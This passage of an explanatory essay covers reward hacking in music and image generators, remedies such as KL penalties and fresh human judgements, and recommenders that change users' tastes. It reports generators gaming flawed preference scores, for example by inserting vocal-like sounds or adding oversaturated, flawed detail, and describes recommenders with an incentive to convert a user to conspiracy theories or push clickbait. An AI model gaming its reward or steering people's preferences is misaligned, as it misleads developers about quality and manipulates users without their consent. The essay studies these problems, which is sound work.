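| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 |
| SAO-small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 |

TangoFlux improved on every measure, while SAO-small's output became less like the reference music and matched the requests slightly less well. TangoFlux started with a very low score, so *TuneJury* could probably correctly identify more of its output as bad. But the SAO-small test used only 30 requests, and the developers collected no new human judgements, so listeners might have preferred the tracks that were less like the reference music.

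Selecting the best of up to 32 tracks did less harm. All four generators in that test ended closer to the reference music than they began, by the same distance measure, although two were closer still when selecting from fewer tracks. Retraining a generator on its own best tracks had worse results. The developers generated 900 tracks, kept the 90 with the highest scores and trained a third generator, FluxAudio-S, on those. One round raised its average score from −0.26 to −0.10 at the most cautious setting, but two more rounds lowered it to −0.43. The tracks also moved further from the reference music with each round.

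Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, found a problem similar to the glitch in the table. They used *TuneJury* scores to train a generator of instrumental music, and it learned to insert vocal-like sounds. *TuneJury* gives higher scores to clips made for requests with lyrics, perhaps because better generators made most of those clips. When they removed the vocals from the training music before scoring it, another measure of distance from reference music fell from 0.515 to 0.337. Some of these sounds still appeared, so they also ran each finished track through a vocal remover three times.

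Image generators have similar problems. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to raise a human-preference score called HPS. Its pictures became vivid and oversaturated, with flaws such as duplicated limbs. They also tested several scoring programs on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one flawed picture and one without obvious flaws. HPS scored the better picture higher in 53% of pairs, and a program called Aesthetic Score did so in only 42%. In an example from *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a generator trained on a newer version of HPS is given a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. It adds a person who wasn't in the prompt, and the picture still scores highly.

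Optimising a flawed score can still be worthwhile. Training Hong and colleagues' generator on HPS introduced new flaws into its pictures, but it also raised the generator's scores on a separate benchmark, from 0.36 to 0.45 for realism and from 0.38 to 0.61 for aesthetics.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising early. In the table above, a service that never chose from more than 100 songs would avoid most of the glitches. Developers who use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a generator's weights to earn higher scores, often subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early and gave no better true score at a given KL divergence.

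Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such a penalty can also fail completely. If the model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more likely than on a bell curve, a generator can earn an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the original. It can do this by producing hugely overrated outputs slightly more often, which barely changes the KL divergence. The penalty works when errors are light-tailed, as on a bell curve. The reward models they examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, though future ones may not.

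Other limits on drift can help. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), raising Aesthetic Score with no limit on drift steadily lowered the pictures' scores from two other scoring programs. Keeping the generator's starting noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise prevented this decline.

Combining scores from several programs helps only if the programs make different mistakes. Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS together with a program that checks whether the requested objects are present. Training progressed more steadily, but the flaws remained because neither program reliably detected them. A third program, tuned on about 200 example pictures to detect flaws, scored the better picture higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to HPS raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55.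 Such additions are still used even when many more votes are available. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a preference model trained on about five million votes and still includes a separate penalty for reward hacking.

Developers can also ask people to judge the new outputs and then update the model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with fresh comparisons before each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the true score. They assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds, but didn't test this.

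*TuneJury* provides some evidence that fresh judgements can restore part of a model's lost accuracy. The model's agreement with Music Arena visitors fell to about 54% for votes from February and March 2026, partly because new generators had appeared. Using about 100 recent votes to shift each new generator's scores up or down recovered about five percentage points. Ten votes used this way worked as well as retraining the model with 250.

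### When recommendations change the listener

In all these examples, people's taste stays the same while the songs or pictures change. But a service that predicts Ana's taste also decides much of what she hears, and people often come to like what they hear repeatedly. In 2020, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner, Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic developed a general theory of this kind of effect. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Announced forecasts can be performative, and so can a recommender's predictions, even if Ana is never told what they are.

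Suppose a service forecasts that Ana will enjoy a jazz track with probability $p$. The higher the forecast, the more jazz it plays her and the more she comes to like jazz, so her actual probability becomes $0.2 + 0.6p$. If the first forecast is 30%, she enjoys 38% of the jazz tracks she hears. The service retrains on this result and forecasts 38%, which raises her actual probability to about 43%. With further retraining, both settle at 50%. A model is performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data that results from its own use. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning methods converges to stability.

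The service might conclude that it has discovered how much Ana likes jazz, although it helped produce the 50% itself. The 50% may also be a poor forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can settle on a stable point with the largest possible error, as it does here. Under the squared-error rule, the average penalty is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% but only 0.20 at a forecast of 0% or 100%. Those extreme forecasts are wrong, since Ana would enjoy 20% or 80% of the tracks respectively, but their penalty is lower because they make her easier to predict.

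A service can therefore reduce its errors in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning fits the model more closely to people's current behaviour, while steering changes that behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a service's ability to steer people its performative power. A service would presumably have little of it if it had few listeners and they also used other services.

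*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction as another name for Goodhart's law. In the glitch example, the score doesn't match what Ana likes, whereas a performative model can predict her taste correctly after every retraining even as her taste keeps changing.

### Which version of the person should count?

If a system can change what someone wants, its designers have to decide whether it should maximise the satisfaction of the person as they were before the change or as they are after it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which the system's actions can change a person's reward function.

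Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will convert him, because the total reaches +100 by the third theory. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-run clicks have a similar incentive.

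Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this but create other problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. The system may also make someone miserable by fulfilling an old ambition. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

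Making the system consider only the next click isn't a complete solution either. Such a system won't convert Bob, because the first video lowers its score by 100 points. But it will offer him clickbait, which gets a click now and makes him trust its recommendations less later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their strictest proposal permits a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

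A less strict approach is to estimate how a recommender will change users' preferences and penalise the worrying changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) does this by comparing the expected effects with reference points such as the user's initial preferences. In simulations, the penalty kept users' preferences closer to those reference points. The estimates would be harder to check with real listeners, because nobody can observe their preferences directly.

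### What people click on and what they want to see

A service that learns from clicks and listening time can also go wrong without changing anyone's taste, because people engage with things they would rather not see. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

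Overall, users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were angrier (by 0.47) and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to what users wanted from political tweets.

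Milli and colleagues then reordered the roughly twenty tweets by what each user had said they wanted. The top ten were less angry, but they included fewer tweets from the other political side and about as much hostility towards it. Following people's stated wishes may therefore narrow what they see. A real service could choose from far more tweets, perhaps including more civil ones from the other side.

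Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 users of X, formerly Twitter, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values expressed by accounts they followed, but a correlation of −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. Replies may explain part of the difference. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replying angrily to a post could therefore lead the algorithm to show someone more posts that anger them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this feedback loop experimentally, and they had suitably labelled engagement data for only 149 people.

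There is less evidence that recommendations change what people think. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers randomly assigned people to different YouTube-style recommendation systems. The system people used affected which videos they watched and for how long, but hardly changed their political attitudes. The experiments couldn't rule out effects from longer exposure. Musical taste may also be easier to change than political opinion, since people usually have less reason to resist a new song than an opposing argument.

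### Is it harmful to change someone's taste?

The concern is that a service may benefit from changing a listener's taste even if the listener doesn't. Suppose it pays lower royalties on generated music and gradually teaches Ana to prefer that music. Her ratings stay high, so the service's own measure shows no problem. But she never agreed to the change, and her new ratings can't show whether it was good for her, because the service helped to produce them.

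However, people always get their tastes from somewhere, including radio stations, friends and teachers. A service that avoided influencing Ana's taste would keep her listening to whatever she liked when she joined. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system's main purpose can be to influence people in beneficial ways, as with a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. Phil Goetz wanted to learn to love the *Great Fugue*, and a program that acted only on his boredom would not have helped him.

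Carroll and colleagues also note that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the conspiracy theories are replaced with something else, even though the mathematics stays the same. Many people would approve if the system introduced him to difficult music that he hated at first and later loved. We therefore can't tell from the numbers describing his reactions whether the influence is harmful. That seems to depend on facts not included in those numbers, such as whether he asked for it, knows it is happening and could easily go back.

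A service could at least measure its own influence with a delayed test like the one proposed earlier for popularity information, this time varying how much jazz people hear. It could then tell its listeners what it found.
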